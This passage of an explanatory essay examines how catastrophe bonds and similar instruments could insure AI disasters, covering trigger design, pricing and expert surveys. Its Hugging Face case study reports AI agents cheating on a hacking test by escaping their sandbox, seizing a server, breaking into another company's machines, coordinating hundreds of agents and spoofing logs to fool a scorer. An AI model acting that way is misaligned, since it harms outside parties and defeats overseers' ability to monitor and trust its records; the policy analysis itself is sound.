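A court award tracks harm well because a judge has looked at the evidence, but Reti and Weil warn in their AI Frontiers proposal that waiting for one would leave victims unpaid and investors uncertain for a long time. A private settlement is not an award, so a developer that settled every case might never trigger its bond. If the contract counts settlements too, the developer can agree to generous ones at the investors' expense. Requiring the developer to pay a share of each settlement would help.

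Industry-wide losses work as a trigger for American storms because a unit of Verisk estimates what each storm cost insurers, and many catastrophe bonds use that estimate. Nobody appears to publish such a figure for AI. Reti and Weil like that an industry total avoids arguments about whose model caused the damage. They accept that it weakens incentives, since the developer that caused the losses would get the same cover as the others.

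Regulators can act over a weekend, but they know what their decision will do to investors. They will find it harder to sign an order that wipes out pension funds' investments and easier to sign one that frees money for victims. Investors may also sue afterwards, as Credit Suisse's bondholders did.

Rating triggers can make a bad situation worse if they require a lot of money at once. In September 2008, downgrades forced the insurer AIG to hand over billions of dollars of collateral within days, and the US government had to rescue it. A developer in that position would have less to spend on fixing whatever had lowered its rating. Reti and Weil's safety surcharge is gentler because it changes only the yearly payment.

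### Before the harm or after it

Court awards and industry losses exist only after someone has suffered a loss, so they suit instruments meant mainly to pay for losses. A liability reserve pays what courts award. A catastrophe bond can use either trigger, because its collateral can stay in safe assets while claims come in.

A regulator's order or a drop in a rating can come earlier, when the danger has grown but nobody has been hurt. These triggers suit CoCos and the variable part of a catastrophe bond's yearly payment, because they make carelessness expensive while the developer can still change course. They are also the only triggers useful against a disaster that would leave nobody to compensate. Bail-in debt is designed to depend on a regulator's decision.

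Some measured events, such as a count of deaths, come after the harm, while others, such as a model's escape from its test environment, may come weeks before it.

Early triggers will sometimes fire when no accident was coming, and investors will charge for that risk. A false alarm matters less if the penalty is a slightly higher payment than if investors lose all their principal.

### Why the share price makes a poor trigger

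A share price could give early warning because it changes all day and needs no auditor, but it can also fall when there has been no accident. Sundaresan and Wang's *Design of contingent capital with a stock price trigger for mandatory conversion* identifies a deeper problem with this trigger, its circularity. The shares and the CoCo are claims on the same assets, so the share price depends on whether traders expect the bond to convert, and conversion depends on the share price.

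The small company from the CoCo section shows how this goes wrong. It has assets of 800, a CoCo of 200, and 100 shares, each worth 6 if the CoCo does not convert.

| Shares the bondholders would get | Price if traders expect no conversion | Price if traders expect conversion | Conversion at or below | Prices that fit the expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6.00 | 5.71 | 5.85 | Both |
| 20 | 6.00 | 6.67 | 6.30 | Neither |
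| 33⅓ | 6.00 | 6.00 | Any level | One |

In the first row, traders who expect no conversion pay 6.00, which is above the trigger, so no conversion happens. If a rumour convinces them that conversion is coming, they pay 5.71, which causes the conversion even though nothing about the company has changed. In the second row, a price of 6.00 would trigger conversion, but conversion would lift the price to 6.67, which is above the trigger, so no price is consistent with the trigger.

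Only the last row is stable, because neither side gains or loses from conversion. But conversion then does not punish shareholders, which defeats the purpose of using a CoCo on an AI developer. Prescott (2011), in *Contingent Capital*, found the same two problems in many theoretical models and summarised market experiments in which they also appeared.

Economists still disagree about the first row, the one that matters here. Pennacchi and Tchistyi (2019) found an error in Sundaresan and Wang's published proof. In Pennacchi and Tchistyi's model, a single share price can exist when conversion rewards bondholders and penalises shareholders. The example above doesn't refute this, because it covers only one moment and their model follows prices over time. A regulator could reasonably wait for economists to settle the question before tying a safety instrument to a share price, particularly since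 a safety event would be a more direct signal.

### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

The best-known attempt to insure a new kind of disaster by tying payouts to a measured event began after the Ebola epidemic of 2013–2016, which killed at least 11,300 people in West Africa. Because money had reached the affected countries slowly, the World Bank set up a facility to send it faster, and in July 2017 it bought $425 million of cover for the world's poorest countries. According to the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020), $320 million came from bonds and $105 million from swaps, contracts under which insurers took the same risk without buying a bond. Donor governments paid the premiums.

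The bonds came in two classes:

- **Class A**, $225 million, covered influenza and coronaviruses. A coronavirus could cost its holders at most 16.67% of their principal.
- **Class B**, $95 million, covered coronaviruses, Ebola, Lassa fever and several other diseases. Its holders could lose everything.

Class A investors earned 6.5 percentage points above Libor, then the standard benchmark interest rate, and Class B investors earned 11.1 points above it, according to Gulf Times' *Deadly virus fails to trigger World Bank's pandemic*. Together, these came to about $25 million a year.

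The World Bank chose the triggers with the World Health Organization, using past outbreaks. For a coronavirus, all of these had to be true:

- At least 12 weeks had passed since the outbreak began.
- The running total of cases had reached 250.
- At least 250 people had died in the developing countries that borrow from the World Bank.
- More than one country had at least 20 deaths.
- Confirmed cases made up more than 20% of the total.
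- Cases in those developing countries were growing exponentially, as calculated by the modelling firm AIR Worldwide.

The waiting period alone ruled out any payment for Covid-19 before 24 March 2020, almost two weeks after the World Health Organization had called it a pandemic. Case counts then failed the growth test once. They passed for the week beginning 31 March, but AIR also needed the following week's data, so it reported the result only in mid-April. Days beforehand, investors looking at the same public case counts still disagreed about the outcome. One asset manager's calculations suggested a loss, while another thought growth was too slow for a payout, Gulf Times reported.

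The payout was $195.84 million, the most the contracts allowed for a coronavirus. According to Artemis, $37.5 million came from Class A bonds, $8.34 million from Class A swaps, and the rest from the whole of Class B, which was $95 million of bonds and $55 million of swaps. Bondholders lost $132.5 million of their $320 million, with payment due on 15 May, according to ProgramBusiness' *Pandemic Insurance for Poor Countries Pays Out $195.8 Million* (2020). The facility divided the money among 64 countries, giving each between $1 million and $15 million, and finished sending it by the end of September.

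Profit's *World Bank pandemic bonds will funnel $196m to 64 poor countries* (2020) notes that some of the instruments failed to pay during the Ebola epidemic that began in 2018. The Ebola cover paid only if at least 20 people died in a second country, and nearly all of the more than 2,000 deaths were in the Democratic Republic of Congo. The same facility had a separate cash fund, controlled by a committee instead of a formula, which sent $50 million for that epidemic. One critic told Gulf Times that the scheme "did not work, even before the Covid-19 pandemic struck".

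The payout can be defended as early for the recipients, because the poorest countries had 4,653 cases, or 0.62% of the world's total, when the outbreak met the last condition. Artemis thought the money might still arrive in time to help. Donors also did well, since the payout exceeded the $107.2 million they had paid in premiums. But by 24 April those countries had 35,195 cases, more than seven times as many, and they still hadn't received the money. The average of about $3 million per country was also very small for a pandemic.

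The World Bank did not renew the cover when it expired in July 2020. Both sides have a point, but the Ebola failure seems more serious, because a contract written in response to Ebola paid nothing in the next big Ebola epidemic. The designers of an AI bond would have less evidence to work from than the World Bank, which had records of earlier outbreaks.

### The Hugging Face breach as a test case

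OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 while they were trying to cheat on a hacking test. The breach is small beside the disasters that AI bonds would cover, but investigators have documented it unusually well. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August gives these dates:

- **26 May:** Agents in training got onto the internet through a software server that should have kept them off it. An internal team noticed some of this around the same time.
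- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alert about agents probing the network. Staff on call traced it to a hacking test and advised that the test need not stop.
- **5 July:** After an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the software server. OpenAI took it offline, made changes, and resumed hacking tests on 7 July.
- **8 July:** Agents found another way onto the internet.
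- **11–13 July:** Agents broke into Hugging Face, ran code on 41 of its production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face disclosed the break-in without knowing who was behind it.
- **19–21 July:** OpenAI noticed suspicious activity, connected it to Hugging Face and made its role public.

Suppose OpenAI had sponsored a $100 million catastrophe bond, a fifth of the $500 million that Reti and Weil imagine for five developers. No such bond existed, so the results below depend on how lawyers would have written the contract.

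| Trigger | Would it have fired? | When | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court-awarded damages | No | – | $0 |
| Measured event: the developer's model runs code on another company's machines without permission | Yes | 11 July, publicly known on 21 July | $100 million |
| Industry-wide losses above $1 billion | No | – | $0 |
| Regulator's order to withdraw a model | No | – | $0 |
| Fall in a safety rating | Only if the auditor saw the alerts | 27 June or 5 July | Perhaps $4 million a year more from OpenAI |

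The court trigger fails because nobody with a loss has sued. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million in computing power to build better defences, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). A Russian account of his CNN interview, *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026), reports that the company of about 200 people has neither the resources nor the desire for a long lawsuit.

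Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a New York non-profit, did sue OpenAI on 29 September, in what appears to be the first public case seeking to hold a developer liable for harm by its rogue systems (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI calls the suit meritless. A recent California law stops defendants from arguing that the AI acted on its own (Lotz 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). That should make damages easier to win, but this suit seeks only a court order.

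California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November, seeking money, according to Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*. A bond triggered by damages would have to specify whether money paid to a state counts. Sostav also reports that Public Citizen and other non-profits have sued four AI companies to halt further development. A trigger based only on damages would not cover that case, even if the non-profits won.

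The measured event triggers a quick, full payout, but nobody knows whether $100 million is close to the actual harm. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, found no tampering with public models, and gave no figure for losses. Even if the full $100 million Delangue requested counted as a loss, it would be a tenth of the $1 billion that the industry trigger requires.

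OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model on 25 July, but no regulator had ordered a withdrawal. A contract could also count a voluntary withdrawal as a trigger, but if the instrument were a CoCo that diluted shareholders, this would give the developer a reason to keep a dangerous model running.

A rating might have done the most good, because it could have fallen before the break-in. OpenAI "missed and failed to act on several warning signs", according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and the alert of 5 July came six days before agents entered Hugging Face's systems. An auditor who visited once a year would probably have missed these signs, but one with a live feed of security alerts might have cut the rating. Moving from the bottom to the top of Reti and Weil's 10–14% price range would have cost OpenAI $4 million a year, and a company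 of its size seems unlikely to have stopped a test over that amount.

An escape from the test environment would have made a better early trigger than any of these. Agents reached the internet on 26 May, 46 days before the break-in. But only the developer would have known about it.

### Defining what the AI did

Reti and Weil suggest one measured event: an AI autonomously gains access to resources above some threshold. A reader of AI Frontiers replied that trigger conditions are probably the hard part and asked what it means for an AI to control resources. The money might sit in a fund in the name of a person who does whatever the AI wants. The AI might trick someone into helping, or find a willing helper. Several AIs from different companies might work together, or a person might release a biological weapon that an AI had helped obtain.

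Lawyers could solve part of this problem by replacing the word "control" with facts that leave traces, such as code from a developer's model running on a machine whose owner had not allowed it. Hugging Face and OpenAI each had records of the July break-in, and the two sets matched on stolen credentials and an outside account that the agents had used. This approach suits hacking but is much less useful for the biological weapon, where the visible act is a person's and only something like a court can judge how much the model contributed.

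Reti and Weil's preferred near-term design combines two triggers. When monitoring detects a specified technical failure, the money goes into escrow, and it is paid out only if a court finds the developer liable. The escrow protects victims if the developer becomes insolvent, and the court's decision protects investors from losing their money to a false alarm. Victims would still wait as long as they would for an ordinary judgment.

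In the Hugging Face case, $100 million would have gone into escrow around 21 July and probably stayed there, because the company with the loss did not want to sue. If OpenAI had to keep paying investors 10–14% a year, a four-year wait would cost it $40–56 million. The design needs a deadline after which an arbitrator decides, and probably an immediate part-payment for people who can't wait.

### Thresholds written into law

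A contract could avoid some of these arguments by borrowing a definition from legislation. For example, it could use the threshold in Anthropic's draft federal bill, which would let a judge halt a model that threatened to cause more than $1 billion of damage or to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the danger would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and arise from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model that had escaped its developer's control. Only the Department of Commerce could ask for the order.

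The Future of Life Institute's model bill uses the same $1 billion figure but counts harm that has already happened, and its threshold for harm to people is 100 deaths or 500 serious injuries. An engineered virus that left 60 people seriously ill would meet Anthropic's threshold for harm to people but not the institute's. An AI-caused power cut that did $600 million of damage could meet the institute's criteria but not Anthropic's, because the institute also counts significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

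Anthropic's test concerns future risk, so a judge's order under it could trigger a CoCo before anyone was hurt. The order would be dated, and a developer could not easily fake or hide it. Outside evaluators would also have to report an imminent risk to the department within 72 hours, and that earlier signal could move a bond's money into escrow. Investors might then press the evaluators not to report. This is speculative because the bill is an early private draft and may never pass.

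The threshold is also high. Baker Botts notes that no incident disclosed so far has caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths, so the harm from the Hugging Face breach would have fallen far short. Someone could still have argued that agents capable of the breach posed a foreseeable risk of much greater harm, and a judge would have had to decide.

A single threshold also encourages disputes over small differences in damage. A $100 million bond that pays out entirely above $1 billion would pay nothing for $999 million of damage and $100 million for $1,001 million. A sliding scale that paid $1 for every $10 of damage between $500 million and $1.5 billion would leave much less to dispute, since it would pay $49.9 million in the first case and $50.1 million in the second.

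### Who wants the trigger to fire

Whether a developer would want to hide or exaggerate an incident depends on the instrument. If the incident dilutes its shareholders through a CoCo or raises its yearly payment, the developer would rather nobody found out. If the developer sponsored a catastrophe bond that pays the incident's victims, it would want the incident to qualify and might overstate it, while the bond's investors would want it not to qualify.

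Even without bonds, developers have reasons to keep incidents quiet. California claims in its lawsuit that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but made only 27 of them public, according to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, which cites NBC News. OpenAI replied that its effort to understand such behaviour had been "extensive and transparent" and that every major laboratory had identified the same problem, as Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reports. A contract can discourage concealment by making it a trigger, with harsher terms than the incident would have brought, but this depends on someone else finding out, as Hugging Face did.

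An outside certifier is the obvious remedy, but the review of the July breach suggests the job would be hard. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety group, to OpenAI for six days. They reported in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. But OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could redact non-public information. The investigators took no payment and disclosed that they had worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future. If $100 million had depended on their findings, both sides would have pressured them much more.

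Their access would not have been enough for a full inquiry anyway. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks a thorough inquiry needs, including complete transcripts, interviews with staff and the ability to run the models involved.

The agents also tampered with the evidence. In roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, they successfully made one command look like another in some places, because they wrongly thought the test's scorer would read their logs. METR saw only small-scale spoofing. But unlike a hurricane, an AI can alter the measurements that decide whether investors pay, if the trigger relies on the developer's own logs. Records on the victim's machines would be safer, though the agents also gained deep access to some of those machines.

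Contract drafters can also stop a trigger from firing by requiring several conditions at once, without anyone hiding anything. Each of the pandemic bonds' six coronavirus conditions sounds reasonable alone. But if a disaster had a 90% chance of meeting each of six independent conditions, it would have only a 53% chance of meeting all six. Real conditions tend to be met together, so the effect is smaller, but extra conditions still make a payout less likely. Before the sale, a regulator could ask the issuer to test its draft contract against a list of past incidents and imagined disasters, and publish which ones would lead to a payout.

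Finally, somebody might cause the event for profit. An investor who hedged as Reti and Weil suggest, with $10 million in the bond and a $50 million bet against technology shares, would lose $10 million in a disaster but gain $20 million if the shares fell by 40%. Most investors couldn't cause an AI accident, but a developer's employees and contractors might be able to. If the measured event were as simple as unauthorised code on someone else's server, a skilled insider would not find it hard to stage. The contract should therefore bar developers' employees and contractors from holding the bond or betting on it. Excluding deliberate acts from the cover would be a worse solution, because victims of sabotage need the money just as much, and investors would have a reason to claim sabotage after any accident.

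## Pricing a risk that has no loss record

Once a contract defines the event that triggers a loss, investors have to decide how much to charge for bearing that risk. Insurers can price hurricane risk using more than 150 years of storm records. Frontier AI has no comparable record of catastrophes, so investors have to estimate the risk from assumptions, hypothetical disasters or expert opinion. These estimates can differ by a factor of ten or more.

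### How a hurricane bond gets its price

Catastrophe bond investors compare the spread, their yearly payment above the safe interest rate, with the expected loss, the share of principal they expect to lose in an average year. The spread divided by the expected loss is called the multiple, and it measures how well the sponsor pays them for taking the risk.

A modelling firm estimates the expected loss before the sale, roughly as follows:

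1. It simulates perhaps 10,000 years of storms, using past records and the physics of how storms form and move.
2. For each simulated storm, it estimates the wind speed at every building the insurer covers, and then the damage.
3. It applies the terms of the insurance policies to turn damage into claims, and the terms of the bond to turn claims into losses for investors.
4. It averages those losses over all the simulated years, including the many years with no loss.

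Artemis' *Oak Global secures 100% upsized $150m debut Quercian Re 2026-1* describes a bond that covers North American storms, earthquakes and wildfires. Investors start to lose money once qualifying losses pass $240 million in a year, which has a modelled chance of 4.6%. The expected loss is 3.29%, so in such a year investors would lose about 72% of their principal on average (3.29 ÷ 4.6).

Insurers and investors bargain over the spread. Artemis' *Plymouth Rock gets $100m Tremont Re 2026-1 cat bond* describes a bond with an expected loss of 2.22% that protects an insurer against storms in Massachusetts and Connecticut. The insurer first offered investors a spread of 4.5–5%, then lowered the range to 4–4.5%, and settled on 4%, a multiple of 1.8 times the expected loss. On $100 million, the insurer pays $4 million a year, and investors expect to lose $2.22 million and keep the other $1.78 million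 as their reward for taking the risk.

### Reworking an estimate for AI

Reti and Weil's proposal in AI Frontiers contains the only detailed price estimate for an AI catastrophe bond. They assume an expected loss of 2% a year. They read past catastrophe bonds as having multiples of roughly 2 to 5, with higher ones for new or poorly modelled risks, and choose 4 to 6 for AI. The rest is arithmetic:

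- Yearly payment: 2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10–14% of the money investors put in.
- Premiums: five developers × $10 million = $50 million a year.
- Cover: $50 million ÷ 14% = about $357 million, and $50 million ÷ 10% = $500 million.

This adds the expected loss to a figure that already contains it. Under the usual definition, a multiple of 4 to 6 on a 2% expected loss gives a spread of 8–12%, and $50 million a year then buys $417–625 million of cover. A spread of 10–14% would be a multiple of 5 to 7. The correction affects the earlier comparison with a cash trust, because at the bottom of the corrected range the bond costs a developer about 8% a year, the same as the trust.

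The 2% matters far more than the correction, and Reti and Weil do not derive it from any model of AI accidents. The next table keeps premiums at $50 million, sets the multiple at 5 and varies only the expected loss.

| Expected loss per year | Roughly one total loss every | Spread | Cover that $50 million a year buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 0.5% | $10 billion |
| 0.5% | 200 years | 2.5% | $2 billion |
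| 2% | 50 years | 10% | $500 million |
| 5% | 20 years | 25% | $200 million |
| 10% | 10 years | 50% | $100 million |

The top row is unrealistic because investors want a minimum return even for very remote risks. The lowest spread on any catastrophe bond sold in the second quarter of 2026 was 1.95%, and at that price $50 million a year would buy about $2.6 billion of cover. That still leaves a range from $100 million to $2.6 billion, and nobody has evidence that would exclude either end.

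The spread also depends on whether the 2% describes the whole bond or each developer. Reti and Weil apply it to the whole pool of money, which implies a chance of about 0.4% a year for each of the five companies. If each company instead had an independent 2% chance of causing a disaster that wiped out the bond, the bond's expected loss would be 9.6%, and a multiple of 5 would mean a spread of 48%.

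Reti and Weil chose the $10 million premium because developers already spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on safety research and compliance, so it isn't based on the risk either. After its listing, Anthropic could easily pay a hundred times as much. The estimate therefore shows how much cover a plausible budget might buy, but not what that cover is worth.

### How little four quiet years prove

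OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and in the four years since then no AI incident is known to have caused $1 billion of damage. That record is too short to show that the risk is small. If the chance of such a disaster were 47% every year, there would still be an 8% chance of getting through four years without one. The usual statistical standard rules out any yearly chance that would make the record less than 5% likely, so four years without a disaster rule out only yearly chances above about 53%. Ruling out a yearly chance of 2% would take about 148 years without a disaster.

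Even that calculation assumes that the risk stays the same from year to year. Developers release more capable models every few months, so a year without losses from an older model is weak evidence about the risk from the next one. Coastal buildings change too, but engineers can measure the features that affect their risk, such as the roof.

Smaller incidents are more common, and insurers often use frequent small losses to estimate rare large ones. Eling's study, which Homeland Security News Wire summarises, found that reported AI incidents and lawsuits in four databases were growing by 29.7% to 62.2% a year. Eling warns against reading these figures as loss estimates, because they also reflect wider use of AI, more reporting and changes in what the databases cover. The databases mostly count events, but insurers need to know how much each one cost.

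Eling recommends narrow policies, low limits and prices based on scenarios. The Geneva Association (2025), a research body for the insurance industry, tested generative AI against a standard list of conditions for an insurable risk and found very large maximum losses among the main problems. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* that many businesses depend on the same few models, so one failure could cause claims at many insurers at once. They suggest asking which obstacle to insurance a new instrument removes. A catastrophe bond can help with very large losses, but it does not supply the missing data, and investors have even less experience with AI than insurers do.

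### How risk aversion affects the price

Economists can work out what an investor should charge for bearing the risk of a disaster once she has settled on its probability, even though other investors may disagree with her estimate. The proposal for AI risk bonds, which would cover harm from systems that depart from their objectives, includes a small model for calculating this price.

The investor has one unit of money. She can put it in a safe asset that returns r, or in an AI bond that returns zero if the trigger is met and R otherwise. She thinks the chance of the trigger being met is F. Her satisfaction from ending up with w is 1 − e^(−aw), where a measures her dislike of risk. Each extra dollar adds less satisfaction than the one before, and the total never exceeds 1.

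- The safe asset gives her satisfaction of 1 − e^(−ar).
- The bond gives her (1 − F)(1 − e^(−aR)) on average, because losing everything gives her zero.
- If the bond is the better deal, investors buy it and its return falls. If it is worse, they sell and its return rises. The market settles where the two are equal.

Setting them equal and solving for R gives:

**R = (1/a) × ln[(1 − F) / (e^(−ar) − F)]**

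With a = 1 and a safe return of 4%, so r = 1.04, the investor wants R = 1.078 when the chance of loss is 2%, a spread of 3.8 percentage points. At a 10% chance, she wants R = 1.267, a spread of 22.7 points. The next table adds a more cautious investor with a = 2.

| Chance of total loss | Spread if a = 1 | Spread if a = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.8 points | 7.7 points |
| 5% | 10.1 points | 23.0 points |
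| 10% | 22.7 points | 75.3 points |
| 20% | 61.1 points | No sale |
| 36% | No sale | No sale |

"No sale" means that the investor would not buy at any return. With a = 1, the safe asset gives her satisfaction of 0.647. The bond can never give her more than 1 − F, so she refuses it once F passes about 35%. The more cautious investor refuses at about 12.5%. Reti and Weil's corrected spread of 8–12% for a 2% risk corresponds to a value of a between about 2 and 2.5. An investor who would accept that spread might therefore refuse the bond at any return if she came to believe the chance of disaster was 12%.

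These numbers assume that the investor puts all her money into one bond, which few investors would do. If she puts in 1% of it, the spread for a 2% risk falls to about 2.1 points when a = 1, barely more than the expected loss. Real catastrophe bond investors hold dozens of bonds and still charge roughly twice the expected loss on many of them, so something outside the model must account for much of what they charge.

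The model leaves out several things that could affect its results. It assumes that the investor has a single figure for F and does not worry that it is wrong, that a disaster does not affect her other investments, and that the bond lasts one period and pays everything or nothing. It also assumes that many competing developers issue bonds, although in practice there would be only a handful. Because it does not include the developer's own decisions, the model shows that the developer of a safer system would pay less, but not that the saving would be large enough to change what a developer does.

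The designers also suggest a way to derive F, the chance that the AI system's overall effect on the world falls below the bond's threshold. They model that effect with a bell-shaped distribution whose width measures how uncertain investors are. If the average is 0, the threshold is −4 and the width is 1, F is 1.8% and the investor with a = 1 charges 3.4 points. If the width doubles to 2 and the average stays at 0, F rises to 11.9% and she charges 28 points.

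The designers conclude from this that a developer can lower its costs by disclosing more, since better-informed investors would have less doubt about the outcome. That holds if the disclosure only removes doubt. But a developer that published a list of escapes from its test environments might also persuade investors that the average outcome was worse than they had thought, which could raise its costs. The bell curve is also optimistic, because it makes extreme outcomes very unlikely, and those are what the bond is meant to cover.

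### Scenarios in place of records

Terrorism insurers faced a similar lack of data after the attacks of September 2001. In November 2002, a new federal law required insurers to offer terrorism cover, so they had to price it. Insurance Journal's *New AIR Estimation Model Helps Insurers Price Terrorism Risk* (2003) describes an early model from AIR, which later did the calculations for the World Bank's pandemic bonds. The model used a database of more than 300,000 structures, mapped an insurer's customers near likely targets, and estimated the losses from particular weapons, from ordinary bombs to nuclear ones. Lyon's *Modelling the unthinkable* reports that when AIR put Washington in its highest risk tier, the city's insurance regulator complained that such models rested on too little data about human behaviour.

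Since 2016 the US Treasury has run a yearly exercise called a data call, which Carpenter wants to copy for AI. Treasury officials describe a hypothetical attack in detail, and insurers calculate what it would cost them. The 2024 scenario was a car bomb containing radioactive caesium at a particular street corner in Atlanta, with the wind direction specified. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. All but the smallest insurers must take part, and at least 90% respond. An earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, produced estimated losses of more than $240 billion. The whole terrorism insurance programme costs the government only $4–7 million a year to run.

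The exercise produces cost estimates but no probabilities, which matter more for a catastrophe bond. Suppose a bond pays out in full after any AI disaster that causes more than $1 billion in damage, and analysts have written three scenarios. The figures are invented.

| Scenario | Chance per year | Damage | Adds to the bond's expected loss | Adds to society's average yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
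| Attack on hospital networks | 1% | $2 billion | 1 point | $20 million |
| Attack on a power grid | 0.2% | $50 billion | 0.2 points | $100 million |
| Engineered virus | 0.05% | $1 trillion | 0.05 points | $500 million |

The bond's expected loss is 1.25%, and four-fifths of it comes from the least harmful scenario. If insurers doubled their estimate of the damage from the virus, society's average loss would rise by $500 million a year, but the bond's expected loss would not change, because investors lose everything they invested either way. A bond investor would therefore need the probabilities, which are still hard to find, while the damage column would be useful to a regulator setting the size of a liability reserve.

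*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that underwriters estimate both the probability and the cost of disasters. Its model adds up the damage from a random number of events, each of random size, and divides possible disasters into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has thought of. One team writes detailed scenarios, and a separate team of underwriters assigns them probabilities and costs. Over many rounds, the scenario writers think of disasters that nobody had imagined before, so the estimate covers more than past events. The paper recommends keeping the teams independent and covering several kinds of risk in parallel. Independence seems important because people who have spent weeks writing a vivid disaster may come to think it likely.

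They expect underwriting to restrain exaggerated fears as well as complacency, by giving implausible stories little weight. The process can't show how much weight to leave for events nobody has imagined. If analysts had run it for OpenAI in 2025, they might have written a scenario about an agent breaking into another company, but it's less obvious that they would have written one about hundreds of agents working together. The simplest version of the model also assumes that events occur independently and at a steady rate, though Carpenter admits that one AI catastrophe could set off others.

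The history of terrorism insurance is less encouraging than it looks because the government carries most of the extreme risk. Carpenter notes that experts thought the risk uninsurable in 2001 and that a thriving market now exists. But even with the government's help, cover is limited. The U.S. Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) puts the combined maximum for insurers and government at $100 billion for 2025, and the nuclear scenario would more than double that limit. Treasury also tracks how much business insurance includes terrorism cover at no additional charge, and a premium of zero gives no information about the risk.

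### What terrorism and cyber bonds cost

Pool Re, the British terrorism reinsurer, has sold catastrophe bonds whose investors have no federal backstop. The prices of these bonds are the best available for a risk that people cause on purpose. Pool Re (2025) announced a £100 million bond at 5.90%, and Artemis reports that another in 2026 paid 5.5%.

| Bond | What it covers | Expected loss | Spread | Multiple |
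|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tremont Re 2026-1 | Storms in two US states | 2.22% | 4% | 1.8 |
| Quercian Re 2026-1 | Storms, earthquakes and fires | 3.29% | 7–7.5% (late offer) | 2.1–2.3 |
| Pool Re, 2025 | Terrorism in Britain | 2.54% | 5.9% | 2.3 |
| Pool Re, 2026 | Terrorism in Britain | 2.52% | 5.5% | 2.2 |
| AI bond (Reti and Weil) | AI catastrophes | 2% (assumed) | 10–14% | 5–7 |

Investors charged hardly more for terrorism than for a mixture of natural disasters. The multiple on Pool Re's bonds has also stayed close to 2.18, its level at the first sale in 2019, according to Artemis. So investors will accept a modelled probability for a risk as unpredictable as terrorism without demanding a huge premium. But Pool Re has two advantages over an AI sponsor: Britain has decades of experience with attacks, and a bomb in London is unlikely to cause a lasting fall in world share prices.

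Cyber bonds are a closer comparison. Several insurers sold the first widely marketed ones in late 2023, at spreads of roughly 9–13%. Their modelled expected losses were mostly between about 1% and 2%, so the ratio of spread to expected loss was well above that on terrorism bonds. Reti and Weil's figures for AI are similar. But there were decades of cyber claims to draw on, and an AI bond with no such record might have to pay more.

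Cyber bonds have also had one partial test, in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. No cyber bond appears to have lost principal as a result. Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, cite the outage as a warning about basis risk. The outage was still useful for pricing, because modellers could compare their simulations with a real failure at a shared supplier. The Hugging Face breach could serve the same purpose for AI, if investigators published what it cost.

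### Paying experts for honest answers

If no loss record exists, a government could ask experts for the probabilities. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes a compulsory insurance programme that does this. The government would pay for AI disasters instead of the developers, and any developer training a model above a certain size would pay a fee for each training run. The fee would depend on an agency's estimates of the damage from various disasters and on their probabilities, taken from a yearly survey of experts.

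In the first section's example, the project had a 1% chance of causing $100 trillion of harm, so a fee equal to the expected harm would be $1 trillion. That would turn the shareholders' average gain of $198 billion into an average loss of $802 billion, the same as society's, and they would drop the project. If the survey put the chance at 0.1%, the fee would be $100 billion and they would go ahead. The decision changes at about 0.2%, so the programme depends on experts estimating a very small probability roughly correctly.

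Experts may not try hard, or may not be honest. A forecasting contest solves this by paying the people whose predictions come true, but nobody can wait for a catastrophe to find out who was right. Trout would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that the psychologist Dražen Prelec published in 2004, which does not need the correct answer:

1. Each expert answers a question, such as whether a model of a certain size has more than a 1% chance of causing a given disaster within a year.
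2. Each expert also predicts what share of the others will say yes.
3. The organiser compares the answers with the predictions. Suppose 30% say yes, but the experts had predicted 20% on average. "Yes" is then surprisingly common and "no" is surprisingly rare.
4. Everyone who said yes scores the logarithm of 30 ÷ 20, which is +0.41. Everyone who said no scores the logarithm of 70 ÷ 80, which is −0.13.
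5. Experts lose points for poor predictions. Someone who predicted 25% loses less than 0.01, while someone who predicted 5% loses 0.32.
6. The organiser pays the experts according to their total scores.

This rewards honesty because people's own opinions are evidence about what others think. An engineer who has watched a model escape its test environment will suspect that colleagues have seen similar things. She therefore expects "yes", her honest answer, to be more common than most people predict, and so to earn her more. This holds only if she believes that most of the others will be honest too.

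Developers would have a strong reason to understate the risk, since lower estimates mean lower fees. A survey prize of a few thousand dollars would not outweigh a fee of hundreds of millions. Trout suggests much larger prizes, or ignoring a developer's answers when setting its own fee, so that admitting to a risk would raise only its competitors' fees. He would also survey far more independent experts than developers, fine collusion and reward whistleblowers. The survey would work only if nobody had run a similar one shortly beforehand, because experts would otherwise copy the earlier results instead of relying on what they knew.

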